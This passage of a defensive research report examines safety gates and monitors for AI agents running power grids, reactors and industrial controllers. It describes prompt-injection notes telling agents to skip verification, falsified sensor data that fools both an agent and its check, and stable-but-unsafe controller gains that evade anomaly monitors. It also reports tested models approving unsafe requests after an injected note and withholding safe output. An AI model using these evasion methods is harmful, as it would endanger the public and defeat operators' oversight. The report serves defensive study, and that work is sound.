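The methods used with people suggest ways to make an AI reviewer more useful. It could run on a different model, form its view before seeing the first agent's reasoning, and check a separate instrument. If someone claiming to be a manager sends a message, the reviewer could contact the manager through a known address. This would provide new evidence, which the reviewer couldn't get by judging whether the message sounds genuine.

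### What the simulator leaves out

The simulated plant is a simplified text model with 14 changing quantities and does not reproduce reactor physics in detail. The researchers also built scenarios for a loss of electrical power and a burst steam-generator tube, but they tested only steady operation and the small leak.

The most important difference between the benchmark and Farley is automatic protection. In the benchmark's leak scenario, the crew has to authorise the emergency injection of water. At Farley, protection systems stop the reactor automatically, and other safeguards start the diesel generators and the injection. Operators mainly confirm that these systems have worked, then begin the recovery. The simulator has alarms for such automatic actions, but Lee and colleagues do not describe an independent safety instrumented system that would override the crew.

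US design rules require this independence. The list of criteria reproduced by CustomsMobile has one entry for the independence of protection systems and another for their separation from the systems that control the plant.

Even the loss of a safety function does not amount to a release of radioactive material. The probability of a release through this route in a given year could be written as

P(A) × P(L | A) × P(F | L) × P(R | F)

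where A is an attack that reaches an AI crew in charge of a real reactor, L is the crew's loss of a safety function, F is the failure of automatic protection and of attempts to restore the function, and R is the failure of the remaining barriers. The benchmark's percentages are estimates of P(L | A) only, for selected attacks on small models in a simplified plant. They cannot be read as the chance of a nuclear accident.

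P(A) is also very small for now, because AI in US nuclear plants mostly assists the staff. According to Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), a summary of an IEEE Spectrum report, nearly all of the country's 94 reactors have had the chance to adopt AI this year, and most have done so. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes one such product, developed with industry bodies. Automatic control is advancing separately. Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (2026) reports that engineers adjusted the power of a university reactor remotely and automatically, for the first time in the United States.

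Human operators will probably stay in charge for some time. US regulations (eCFR) require licensed staff to monitor reactors continually, even at new plants designed to handle accidents without relying on operators. The benchmark's fourth channel, in which a corrupted assistant gives the crew false information, is therefore the closest to current practice. In a real plant today, a licensed person would read that information before anyone acted on it.

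## False grid data that deceives an agent and its safety check, 2026

A safety gate that runs fixed equations seems a safer reviewer than a second AI agent because a forged message cannot persuade it. But the gate still needs readings of the equipment's condition, and it often gets them from the same sources as the agent. If those readings are false, the agent may propose something dangerous and the gate may approve it.

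*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested safety checks for an AI agent on a simulated local power grid with many solar panels. When an attacker falsified the panels' data, a conventional check approved 95% of the unsafe requests to export more power. A check that also used independent meters approved 3.1% of them, but it refused 22% of safe requests.

### From a solar request to a voltage limit

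When houses with solar panels generate more than they use, the surplus flows back along the local line and raises its voltage, which can exceed its limit if many houses export at once. *Prosumer-Driven Optimisation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes* (Nimalsiri, Mahdavi and Ratnam, 2026) describes how Australian network companies manage this. Traditionally each customer had a fixed export limit, such as 5 kW per phase, low enough to be safe under almost any conditions. Some companies now send limits that change with the state of the grid. Energex recalculates them every 5 minutes and SA Power Networks every 15. If an inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid, loses contact with the company, it falls back to a low fixed limit, such as 1.5 kW per phase.

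Conventional software calculates those limits. In Xia's design, an AI agent decides on individual requests, such as one to export more power from a group of solar systems that an earlier limit is holding far below what the sunshine allows. The agent studies the grid with software tools and proposes an answer, which a safety gate checks before anything changes.

Engineers usually express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value. Xia uses the US limits of 0.95 to 1.05, or 114 to 126 volts on a 120-volt supply. For each point on the line, the gate calculates

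voltage after the change = estimated voltage now + predicted rise

The predicted rise comes from a computer model of the grid, often called a digital twin. The gate approves the request only if the result is within the limit everywhere.

### What error tests can catch

The estimated voltage is calculated, because a local grid has far more connection points than meters. State estimation combines the available readings with a model of the network to work out the most likely condition of the whole grid. *Maximising distributed energy resources using state estimation* (Livingston, 2022) describes such a system in Queensland. Its engineers found that without state estimation they would have had to set cautious export limits from substation readings, because there are few monitors further down the line.

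An estimator can also test its readings for errors. It compares each reading z with ẑ, the value that the finished estimate implies, and adds up the differences:

J = Σ ((z − ẑ) / σ)²

Here σ is the usual error of that meter. A large J means that the readings do not fit together.

Suppose 100 kW flows into a junction, and meters on the two lines leaving it read 60 and 40 kW. If the second meter breaks and reads 70 kW, the readings no longer add up, and J rises because it measures disagreement between them. But if someone falsifies several readings so that they still add up, J stays low.

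*False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed in simulations that an attacker could use false meter readings to change an estimate of the grid's state without triggering the existing tests. The attacker needed to know the grid's layout and control the right meters, which may be inside guarded substations.

False data can be harder to detect on local grids, because they have fewer spare readings. Xia's estimator fills the gaps with forecasts of electricity use that are typically off by about 30%. If a solar system sends a false report, the estimator may have no accurate reading nearby to check it against. In Xia's tests, the attack typically raised the error statistic by 0.9, while a rise of about 30 was needed to set off an alarm.

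Estimators also fail without an attacker. According to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, operators at the Midwest's regional grid organisation noticed at 12:15 pm on 14 August 2003, the day of a huge blackout in the United States and Canada, that their state estimator was not producing a correct result. Operators get no such sign of a problem when an estimator receives consistent false data.

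### Stuxnet's replayed readings

Attackers have deceived a plant's monitoring before. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses an early version of Stuxnet that targeted the system protecting Iran's uranium centrifuges from excess gas pressure. The malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the process. Operators' screens and any alarm software would have shown normal operation, and the plant's own control program kept running on the recorded values. The protection system could not act as an independent check because the attackers had taken it over.

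Langner found that the better-known later version, which changed the centrifuges' speed, suspended the normal control program instead of replaying data, so any display would have kept showing the last speeds recorded before the attack. Many accounts, however, attribute the replay to this version. Staff in the centrifuge hall might have heard the machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection, and no program on the controllers could have falsified that sound.

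Langner considers the damage at the plant unclear, partly because nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected. The code is good evidence of what the attackers intended, but weaker evidence of how well the deception worked.

### A gate that keeps to its own rules

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, August 2026) describes a gate for AI agents that work on larger power grids. An agent may propose changing a generator's output, disconnecting a line or cutting supply to some customers. The gate calculates the effect using a simplified model of the grid and blocks any action that would isolate part of the grid, overload a line or generator, or cut off too much supply.

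Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a standard grid model with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. A random program stood in for a hijacked agent and made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 attack trials. All of them would have gone through without a gate. A filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 through. TwinGridShield let none through and blocked no safe proposals.

The same model also determined which proposals counted as unsafe, so the zero is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Rafy acknowledges that the result shows the program applies its rules correctly, but doesn't show that the grid would be safe if the model were wrong.

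A further test deliberately introduced errors into the model. When every line could carry 20% less power than the model assumed, the gate accepted 30% of the unsafe actions, and with a 5% error it accepted 10%. Errors of up to 20% in the electricity demand readings did less harm, with 5.6% accepted, because some readings were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled out. Overstated line ratings all push the gate towards approval, which is the effect an attacker who falsifies readings would want.

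Rafy assumes that the attacker controls only the text the agent reads and that the gate's grid data is trustworthy. Rafy's model also leaves out voltage. Xia tested a voltage gate against an attacker who controls some of the data.

### A true grid and a false picture

Xia built two versions of the same local grid: the true grid, which neither the agent nor the gate can observe directly, and the operator's picture of it, put together from records, forecasts and readings. The grid is a standard 123-bus test model with 26 added solar systems that can produce a total of 8.13 megawatts.

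Each of the 1,654 requests comes from two to five solar systems that are producing no more than a fifth of what they could. Xia set the requests close to the limit to make the test hard. Safe requests would bring the highest true voltage to between 1.04 and 1.0495 times the nominal voltage, and unsafe requests to between 1.0505 and 1.065 times. On a 120-volt supply, the worst case is about 128 volts, less than two volts over the limit. The simulation covers only steady conditions, so it does not show whether equipment would fail or customers would lose power.

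The attacker controls the online service that relays readings from the solar systems and knows the operator's model of the grid. Such access is plausible, since *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (2026) finds that attackers could already cause significant disruption through exposed solar inverters on Oahu, Hawaii. The attacker cannot alter the substation's readings or customers' smart meters, which report through a separate channel.

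The table shows how the gates performed against this attacker and against an accidental error in which the records list a solar power system under the wrong phase of the three-phase grid.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false solar data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase in records | Safe requests refused, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid model without error tests | 100% | 43% | 2% |
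| Conventional gate: grid model with error tests | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Conventional gate, limit lowered by 0.5% | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Conventional gate, limit lowered by 1% | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Conventional gate that asks the solar systems again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Smart meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Smart meters used to recalculate the result | 3.2% | 28% | 21% |
| Recalculation plus a partial trial | 3.1% | 12% | 22% |

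The requests are spread over several kinds of error, so the main figures rest on smaller samples of 147 unsafe requests with false solar data and 148 safe ones with correct data. The gates' margins of error still don't overlap, running from 90% to 97% for the conventional gate and from 1.3% to 7.3% for the best one.

Stricter limits protected poorly. An attacker who knows about a safety margin can lower the estimate enough to satisfy it, but honest customers near the limit cannot. Requesting the solar systems' readings a second time barely helped, because the attacker answers that request too.

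### The same check with two readings

A hypothetical example shows why the independent meters helped. Suppose the true voltage at the end of a line is 1.046, but false data has lowered the estimate to 1.038. The limit is 1.050. The requested export would raise the voltage by 0.008, which would bring the estimate to 1.046, within the limit, but the true voltage to 1.054, above it.

| Starting value | Calculation | Decision |
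|---|---|---|
| False estimate | 1.038 + 0.008 = 1.046 | Approve |
| Independent reading | 1.046 + 0.008 = 1.054 | Refuse |

Both rows use the same model, rise and limit. Only the source of the starting value differs.

Checking only whether the meter's reading was close to the estimate let 58% of unsafe requests through, because a small change to the estimate can go unnoticed. Suppose the attacker lowers the estimate only to 1.041, so that the conventional gate predicts 1.049 and approves the request. The meter's reading of 1.046 is 0.005 higher than the estimate, but smart meters in the simulation are typically off by about 0.003, so a gate that only compares the two could easily treat the difference as ordinary error. Recalculating the prediction from the meter's reading still gives 1.054.

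Another option is to feed the meter reading into the state estimator, but the estimator then gives the false solar readings similar weight. In Xia's tests, four meter readings typically removed only 16% of the false shift. In the example, that would raise the estimate from 1.038 to about 1.039, and the request would still pass. When Xia tuned both methods to refuse about the same share of safe requests, the estimator with the extra readings approved 32% of unsafe requests, while the recalculating gate approved 8%.

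Giving all solar data much less weight in the estimator closed most of that gap, but the operator has to know in advance which source to distrust. When the attacker controlled only the data from the systems making the request, this version did better than recalculation because the estimator still had plenty of untampered solar readings.

The gate's reliability also depends on which meters it reads. Xia's gate reads those with the largest predicted voltage rise. When it instead read those with the highest estimated voltage, unsafe approvals increased from 3.2% to 15%, because the attacker could lower the estimate at the most dangerous point and keep the gate from reading the meter there.

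Meter errors set a limit on what the gate can promise. If a meter's reading is too high by e, and the actual rise exceeds the predicted one by at most η, then after an approved request

true voltage ≤ 1.050 − e + η

If a meter reads 0.003 too low (e = −0.003), the true voltage could therefore reach 1.053, even with a perfect prediction. If it reads 0.003 too high, the gate would block a safe request that would have ended at 1.048. Most of the gate's wrong refusals were like this, very close to the limit. The recalculating gate refused 56% of safe requests that would have ended within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% below it.

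### Two approvals from one estimate

Xia included a simple script that trusted the estimate and the grid model, as a careless agent might, and it approved exactly the same requests as the conventional gate. The second approval added no information because both followed from the same estimate. An operator who sees an agent propose a change and a gate approve it may wrongly feel that two separate systems have confirmed it.

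The value of an approval depends on how much more often the gate approves safe requests than unsafe ones. After an approval, the odds that a request is unsafe are

odds before × P(approval | unsafe) / P(approval | safe)

With correct data, the conventional gate approved 3% of unsafe requests and 97% of safe ones. If half of all requests are unsafe, an approved request has a 3% chance of being unsafe. Under false data, the gate approved 95% of unsafe requests. If it still approves 97% of safe ones, an approved request has a 49.5% chance of being unsafe, so the operator learns almost nothing from the approval. The best gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests and 78% of safe ones, which lowers that chance to about 4%.

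In practice far fewer than half of requests would be unsafe, but the ratio is the same. The operator cannot tell which case applies, because the conventional gate approves the request and its error tests come back clean in both.

In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) tested another kind of check on a simulated grid. It examines the messages sent among a forecasting agent, a state estimator and a dispatching agent, and tests whether they agree with each other, with measurements and with the grid's physics. The check was good at catching impossible voltages and unsafe commands, but it mostly missed old messages that an agent repeated as if they were new, because such messages are internally consistent, much like the recorded readings that Stuxnet replayed.

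A rival method that recomputed each message with five separately trained models caught these repeats far more reliably. It would not help against false measurements, because all five models would receive the same false data.

Bahi and Masrur also found that only 3 of 257 episodes with forecaster or estimator errors led to an unsafe action. Those errors were random, and the grid was usually not close to its limits. Xia's attacker chose errors to hide a particular violation, and every request was near the limit. These two factors probably explain much of the difference in results.

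### Attacks adapted to each gate

Xia then let the attacker study each gate and choose the most effective false data against it. The attacker knew which meters a gate would read but could not see or change their readings.

While developing these attacks, Xia found that the recalculating gate took its starting voltage from independent meters but still relied on corrupted data, the solar systems' reports of their own output, to predict the voltage rise. If false reports shrank the rise in the invented example from 0.008 to 0.002, the gate would calculate 1.046 + 0.002 = 1.048 and approve the request. In a new set of 143 unsafe requests, the best gate approved 87%, and the estimators with extra meters approved 98%.

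Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the export limits that the operator had set, which the attacker could not change. This hardly affected normal operation. The next table shows the results with the fix in place.

| Gate, after the fix | Unsafe requests approved under the attack chosen for it |
|---|---|
| Recalculation plus a partial trial | 20% |
| Estimator with extra meters, less weight on solar data | 36% |
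| Estimator with extra meters | 78% |

The best gate approved 11% of the same requests when the attacker had prepared for the conventional gate, so adapting the attack to the best gate nearly doubled its success rate. Most of the requests it approved would have exceeded the limit only slightly. Of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, the best gate approved 1.7% and the estimator with extra meters approved 43%. Xia had predicted that at least 90% of the adapted attacks would change the expected rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% stayed within that range.

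The attacker in Xia's tests chose from a fixed set of 18 candidates for each request, so a more inventive attacker might do better than 20%.

### Claude agents with their own meters

Xia also tested whether AI agents would accept the false grid data. Three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) had tools to run the state estimator, predict the effect of a request and read up to 12 smart meters. Each tool's output had a label giving its source. The agents could try out up to half of a request and watch the effect before deciding whether to approve all or part of it, refuse it or pass it to a person.

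The table shows how many unsafe requests led to a voltage violation when no gate checked the decision. In the second column, the attacker added a prompt injection, a note that the request needed no verification.

| Decision-maker | False data | False data and note | Wrong phase in records | Share of safe export released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that trusts the estimate | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 | 13 of 23 | 100% |
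| Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 4 of 23 | 73% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 23 | 76% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 23 | 68% |

Xia had expected the agents to fail as the conventional gate did, but they usually checked the smart meters without being told to. When the meters disagreed with the estimate, the agents reduced the request, refused it or passed it on. A second, subtler version of the false data did not deceive them either.

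The agents were not reliably cautious. After reading the note, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without checking any meters. Sonnet read 12 meters before wrongly approving one request, but all 12 were at the solar systems making the request, and none was where the model predicted the largest rise. Xia's best gate, applied afterwards to the agents' decisions, would have stopped all three approvals.

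The agents also held back more power than necessary, releasing 68% to 76% of the safe export, while the trusting script combined with the best gate released 96%. In this test, a simple script behind a well-informed gate was therefore almost as safe as the agents, and more useful.

Written rules were a poor substitute for the gate. When Xia put the checking procedure into the agents' instructions, violations caused by the wrong phase fell from 4 to 1 for Haiku but rose from 1 to 4 for Sonnet and from 0 to 2 for Opus, changes small enough to be chance. A script that followed the written procedure exactly still let 6 of 23 through, because rules simple enough to write in a prompt were less precise than the gate's statistical tests.

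In the last experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. Haiku called it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them, even though some cases contained the misleading note. Making the gate compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining violations were requests the gate had wrongly approved. But for a script that never called the gate, compulsory checking prevented all 72 violations by blocking every request.

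Compulsory checking therefore mainly protects against an agent that stops checking, for example because of a more persuasive injection. The experiments used one family of models and tools designed by Xia, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents. An agent without access to independent meters would have had little chance of noticing the false data.

### The price of a second source

Many grids already have suitable meters at customers' premises. The US Energy Information Administration counted 118.7 million advanced meters in 2021, 72% of all US electricity meters. But some of these record only hourly consumption and report once a day, while a gate needs a voltage reading on request. Xia notes that even an on-request reading takes minutes, which is slow for a network that updates its limits every five minutes.

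Reading more meters improves safety but causes more wrong refusals, because each extra meter is another chance for an error to cross the limit. With one meter per request, Xia's best gate approved 19% of unsafe requests under false data and wrongly refused 11% of safe ones. With 16 meters, it approved 0.2% of unsafe requests and refused 37% of safe ones. More accurate meters avoid this trade-off. When Xia reduced the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1%, the recalculating gate's wrong refusals fell from 36% to 9%, and its unsafe approvals also fell.

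A wrong refusal leaves the old export limit in force, so the customer loses some solar income but the grid is not endangered. Xia's gate sends refused requests to a human operator and reports which check failed. If most of these requests turn out to be safe, the operator may start approving them out of habit, as users of coding assistants do.

Xia suggests reading the independent meters only for requests that are close to the limit in the grid model, because the gate seldom refuses others. This would save time, but it would bring back the original weakness, because the gate would not read the meters if false data made a dangerous request look well within the limit. Also reading them for a random sample of other requests would reduce that risk.

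The smart meters are also only partly independent. Their readings come through a separate channel, but the records of which phase each meter is on are the same ones the grid model uses. If those records are wrong, the model predicts the voltage rise on the wrong phase and the gate may look up the wrong meter. This is why recalculation alone approved 28% of unsafe requests with a wrong phase. In the partial trial, the gate allows a quarter or half of the requested export and checks whether the voltage responds as the model predicts. This reduces the approval rate to 12%. The trial can push the voltage over the limit, but this happened in only 0.1% of the simulated trials with a wrong phase.

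An attacker who also controlled the smart meters could defeat the gate. In the invented example, if a meter falsely reported 1.038, the gate would approve the request, just as the conventional gate did. Xia did not simulate such an attack, but the gate approved 82% of unsafe requests when it recalculated from the solar systems' own voltage readings, which the attacker controlled. This suggests that false meter readings would have a similar effect.

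A utility can make this attack harder by keeping the two channels under different accounts, suppliers and networks, so that one intrusion does not reach both. It could also send a technician to measure the voltage when a large request depends on only a few readings. That would be far too slow for a limit that changes every five minutes, but it could work for a permanent increase in the export limit for a group of solar systems.

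## Altered tuning of a physical controller, 2026

An AI agent can influence a machine indirectly by choosing the settings of a conventional controller. The controller reads the sensors and drives the valves, while the agent changes how strongly the controller reacts. An attacker who corrupts the agent could push the process past a safe limit even if every sensor reading is accurate and every command comes from the proper controller. So far, the evidence for such attacks comes from mathematics and simulation.

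### What the agent adjusts

Conventional controllers work by feedback, measuring the effect of their last action to choose the next one. The simplest kind multiplies the error, the gap between the setpoint and the measured value, by a number called the gain. If the pressure is 2 bar too low and the gain is 5% of valve travel per bar, the controller opens the valve by 10%. With a gain of 20% per bar, it opens the valve by 40%. The PID controllers common in industry have three gains, one each for the current error, the error built up over time and how fast the error is changing.

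Engineers often choose a controller's gains by watching how the process responds and adjusting them. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) gives this job to AI agents. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which a model repeatedly receives the current gains and some measures of performance, then proposes new gains. An agent could also change the setpoint, as at the Korean test plant, or the limits on how far and how fast a valve may move. This design suits language models because they often take seconds to answer, too slow to drive many control loops directly.

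### Two stable loops, one of them unsafe

A loop is stable if the process settles down after a disturbance instead of swinging more and more widely. Overshoot is how far the process goes past its target before settling, as a percentage of the requested change. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains that a fast response calls for higher gains, but too high a gain may make the loop unstable. Overshoot can become dangerous at gains well below that level.

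For a simple second-order system, a standard model of a process that can oscillate, the overshoot depends only on the damping ζ, a measure of how quickly the swings die away:

overshoot = e^(−πζ / √(1 − ζ²))

Suppose an operator raises the pressure in a vessel from 0 to 10 bar, and the vessel's safe limit is 12 bar.

| Damping | Overshoot | Peak pressure | Stable? | Below 12 bar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
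| 0.7 | 4.6% | 10.5 bar | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 | 53% | 15.3 bar | Yes | No |

The pressure stays below the limit only if the damping is above about 0.46. In the simplest loop of this type, raising the gain about twelvefold reduces the damping from 0.7 to 0.2 without making the loop unstable.

Bad tuning can also go unnoticed. With a damping of 0.2, a change from 9 to 10 bar peaks at only about 10.5 bar, so the vessel might run normally for weeks until someone restarts it from zero. Bad tuning can also happen without an attacker. In an example from *When control meets large language models*, gains chosen by the model DeepSeek-R1 produced about 20% overshoot, which would just reach 12 bar in this vessel. Real processes are often more complicated, and a University of Illinois course page recommends using such formulas only as rough guidelines.

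### A vehicle that stays stable

*Stable but Unsafe* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) examines what an attacker could do with gains that pass a stability check. An agent sends the gains to the controller, and both reject any gain that would make the loop unstable. The attacker knows how the equipment behaves and can read the gains the agent sends. The attacker either replaces those gains in transit or corrupts the agent itself, for example through prompt injection or false entries in its memory, but does not tamper with the sensors or the commands to the equipment.

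The only system tested was a computer model of a heavy vehicle's sideways motion, turning and roll. The control loop was stable both with its normal gains and after one malicious update. With the normal gains, a disturbance could grow to at most 3.07 times its original size before dying away. After the update, it could grow to 244.3 times, peaking one second after the change.

The figure of 244 combines speeds and angles in a single number, so it does not measure how far the vehicle would leave its path. The model also has no lane edge and no limit on how far the wheels can turn. Eslami and Yu argue that such a swing could take a vehicle out of its lane or require more steering than it can provide. They altered the gains directly, without running an AI agent, so the result does not show how often an attacker could get an agent to issue such gains.

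They also simulated a slow drift, in which an update every second changed the gains slightly. The loop became unstable after 138 updates. A stability check would block the update that crossed the boundary, but by then the loop would have almost no margin left, and a heavier load might destabilise it. The researchers' formula guaranteed stability for only two updates, so it is too conservative to show when someone would need to step in.

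### Why the readings look right

Many security monitors predict what the sensors should read and raise an alarm if the real readings differ. Leaving out noise and the monitor's own corrections, the comparison is

actual next state = A × actual state + B × command

predicted next state = A × estimated state + B × command

where A and B describe how the equipment behaves. The command is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when the monitor subtracts one from the other. The gain affects only the command, which means that changing it does not increase the difference. The equipment responds to a badly chosen command just as the model predicts.

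Eslami and Yu show this for a monitor that receives the same commands as the equipment. In practice, a very large swing might still reveal the attack, because a fully open valve no longer follows such a simple model. But the process could have passed its limit by then.

The independent meters that helped against false grid data would not help here, because they would show the same readings as the main sensor. But the attack does not hide the pressure, so an ordinary high-pressure alarm would still sound, and a safety instrumented system could still shut the process down.

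Eslami and Yu suggest protecting gains in transit to the controller by authenticating them or having the controller report back what it received. Neither measure detects a corrupted agent, because the agent sends the bad gain itself. For that case, they propose calculating the remaining stability margin and the worst possible swing for every new gain, and rejecting any gain whose swing is too large. They call these ideas preliminary and did not test them. The calculation also requires an accurate model of the equipment.

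### SiLR's rule for actions

*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate that checks an agent's proposed actions when equipment is already outside its limits. Recovery may take several steps, so the gate has to allow some actions that leave the equipment outside its limits.

SiLR tests each action on a copy of a simulator and allows it only if nothing new goes over its limit and no existing violation grows by more than about 5%. For example, an action might change the overloads on two power lines from 10 units each to 19 and 0.1. The total would fall from 20 to 19.1, so a gate that checked only the total would allow the action. SiLR blocks it because one overload would nearly double.

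The researchers compared several gates on a simulated power grid and on simulated buildings with batteries. For each gate, the table shows how many recovery attempts succeeded on the grid, how many attacks of the kind just described got through, and what share of all the unsafe actions the researchers listed would have been allowed. The grid actions in the fourth column come from states where both voltages and line loads were outside their limits.

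| What the gate requires | Recoveries, of 120 | Attacks allowed, of 120 | Unsafe grid actions allowed, of 42,410 | Unsafe building actions allowed, of 11,311 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything back within limits | 0 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Little or no rise in the total violation | 96 | 43 | 41% | 64% |
| No new violations | 113 | 11 | 63% | 4% |
| SiLR's full rule | 120 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

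The strictest gate prevented every recovery because it blocked the first step. In one grid test, a gate based on totals let the load on a line rise from 212% to 282% of its rating during a recovery.

In another 60 runs, the attacker could rewrite the agent's instructions and add false text to everything it read, but could not alter the simulator or the gate. Some attacks told the agent that all readings were normal, and others told it to waste time on tiny changes. No run ended with worse violations than if the agent had done nothing, or with a false report of recovery. Runs in which the agent only stalled did not count as successful attacks, although leaving a line overloaded might be all an attacker wants.

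As in Rafy's tests of a grid gate, the same simulator both predicted the results of actions and produced them, so the zeros hold only if the simulator is accurate. The 5% allowance can also compound, because SiLR compares each action with the state just before it. After 15 steps, an overload could have doubled without any single step breaking the rule.

SiLR also calculates only where the system will settle. In the pressure example, both loops settle at 10 bar, so this type of gate would accept either.

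### Bounds on settings and checks on the path

The simplest protection against altered tuning is a permitted range for each setting. This stops extreme values but can allow a dangerous combination of gains that are each within range. Engineers can make the ranges narrow enough for every combination to be safe, but that leaves the agent little room to adjust the settings. A permitted range also doesn't stop an attacker from moving a setting from one end to the other in small steps.

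A path check simulates what the process will do after a change. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes one for machines that process material in a continuous sheet. Every change the AI proposes must keep the simulated machine within its limits throughout the forecast. In the pressure example, such a check would detect the 15.3 bar peak and reject the change.

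It would find that peak only if it simulated the rise from zero. If it tested a change from 9 to 10 bar instead, it would accept the same gains. Like the grid gates, it depends on an accurate model and true readings.

A path check handles slow drift better than a range if it tests the complete new tuning against the 12 bar limit each time. The first small step that takes the damping below about 0.46 then fails the check. But the attacker can still bring the peak to just under 12 bar, leaving no room for a disturbance. A limit on the total change since a person last approved the tuning would stop the drift sooner. Joo and Kim's gate had such a cumulative limit for setpoints.

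### A simpler controller that takes over

Another option is to let the AI run the process until the process nears an unsafe state, then hand control to a simpler controller. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that factories could install new control software without risking a breakdown. In one demonstration, they invited audience members to put bugs into the software balancing an upright pendulum, and the system kept its basic level of control.

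Sha (2008) calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with a sorting program. A simple, proven program backs up a faster one that nobody has proved correct, and the system checks the faster program's answer before using it. A physical process is harder to protect because nobody can take back a command that has already moved the equipment, so the simple controller must take over while it can still recover.

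Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system around a neural network that balanced a real pendulum. Every 2 milliseconds, a monitor calculated

score = xᵀPx

where x lists the pendulum's angles and speeds, and P is a fixed set of weights. A score of 0 means perfect balance, and 1 marks the edge of the region from which the researchers calculated that the simple controller could recover. The monitor switched to the simple controller when the score reached 1 and returned control to the network only once it had fallen below 0.1. The gap prevents rapid switching back and forth, which could itself make the pendulum unstable. When someone gave the pendulum a strong push, the network began to lose control, and the simple controller restored the balance.

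The method fails if the calculated region includes a state from which the simple controller cannot recover. Nesti and colleagues searched for such states while varying their model by 5% and found none, though they note that this does not guarantee there are none. A single bad command, which an attacker might look for, could also carry the pendulum past the edge of the region between two checks. A monitor can prevent this by predicting one step ahead, but theirs did not, partly to save computing time and partly because the problem never arose in their experiments.

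If an AI agent tunes the main controller, the backup needs fixed gains that the agent cannot change. Otherwise the attacker could corrupt both controllers. The monitor also needs true readings, and engineers have to recalculate the recoverable region whenever a failure changes what the backup can do.

### When the takeover comes too late

Many plants start their recovery procedure at a fixed alarm level, which may leave too little time if the process is changing unusually fast. Suppose a tank overflows at a level of 100, its alarm sounds at 95, and its inlet valve takes 5 seconds to close. If the level rises by 0.5 per second until the valve is shut, it stops at 97.5. If it rises by 2 per second, the tank overflows even though the alarm and the valve both work.

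Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, searched for attacks that exploit this weakness on three industrial testbeds: a miniature factory and simulated chemical and water plants run by real PLCs. Each of the attacker's changes stayed within the permitted limits, and the attacker lost access as soon as an alarm sounded. The planned recovery then failed in 392 of 517 scenarios. In 222 of these, it could not restore the process in time or keep it within its main limit. In the other 170, the recovery itself broke another limit, for example by venting gas faster than downstream equipment could make it harmless.

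The researchers had deliberately looked for these scenarios. Two other methods of generating attacks produced such failures only 7% and 8% of the time. The testbeds also had no separate safety systems, and the attacker wrote to the PLCs directly instead of going through an AI agent. A corrupted agent with permission to change the same settings could make the same kinds of changes.

Earlier alarms, limits on how fast settings could change, and extra recovery steps reduced the failures from 392 to 111. An earlier alarm leaves more time to recover, but an alarm set too early will often sound when nothing is wrong, and operators may start to ignore it.

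Abbas and colleagues also studied the steam boiler of a working fertiliser plant, using its control program and 12 days of records without touching the plant. In their simulation, a series of permitted changes slowly lowered the boiler's water level and then sped up the fall. The alarm worked and the recovery began at once, but the water kept falling until the protection system shut the boiler down. This unplanned stop prevented anything worse. After the engineers reviewed the result, the plant changed its guidance so that operators step in earlier and check that the valves respond.

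## Government rules for AI in industrial plants, 2025 and 2026

Between December 2025 and May 2026, government agencies published three documents that address many of the weaknesses in the earlier cases. All three are guidance, which companies are not legally required to follow. The European Union has binding rules, but the main ones for AI in critical infrastructure do not apply until December 2027.

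CISA and eight partner agencies issued the December principles for AI in OT. In April 2026, CISA, the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. Zero trust means assuming that intruders are already inside the network and granting access according to identity, context and risk. The April guide has no advice specific to AI, but its controls would restrict an AI agent as well as an intruder. In May, ASD's ACSC and agencies in four allied countries published guidance on AI agents in ordinary IT systems, which refers readers to the December principles for OT. An operator whose agent writes to a PLC would need to combine all three documents.

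### Low-risk tasks in critical places

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Yet they also say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". The agencies name no installations and give no figures, so their document is weak evidence of how many agents can affect equipment.

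Both statements can be true if most of those agents do low-risk jobs. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) describes a project that uses language models in a system that prepares power-grid data and locates cyber threats. A mistake in that work might mislead an analyst, but it would not open a breaker. The agencies seem to expect some riskier uses, because they also recommend that several agents and a person agree before any high-stakes action.

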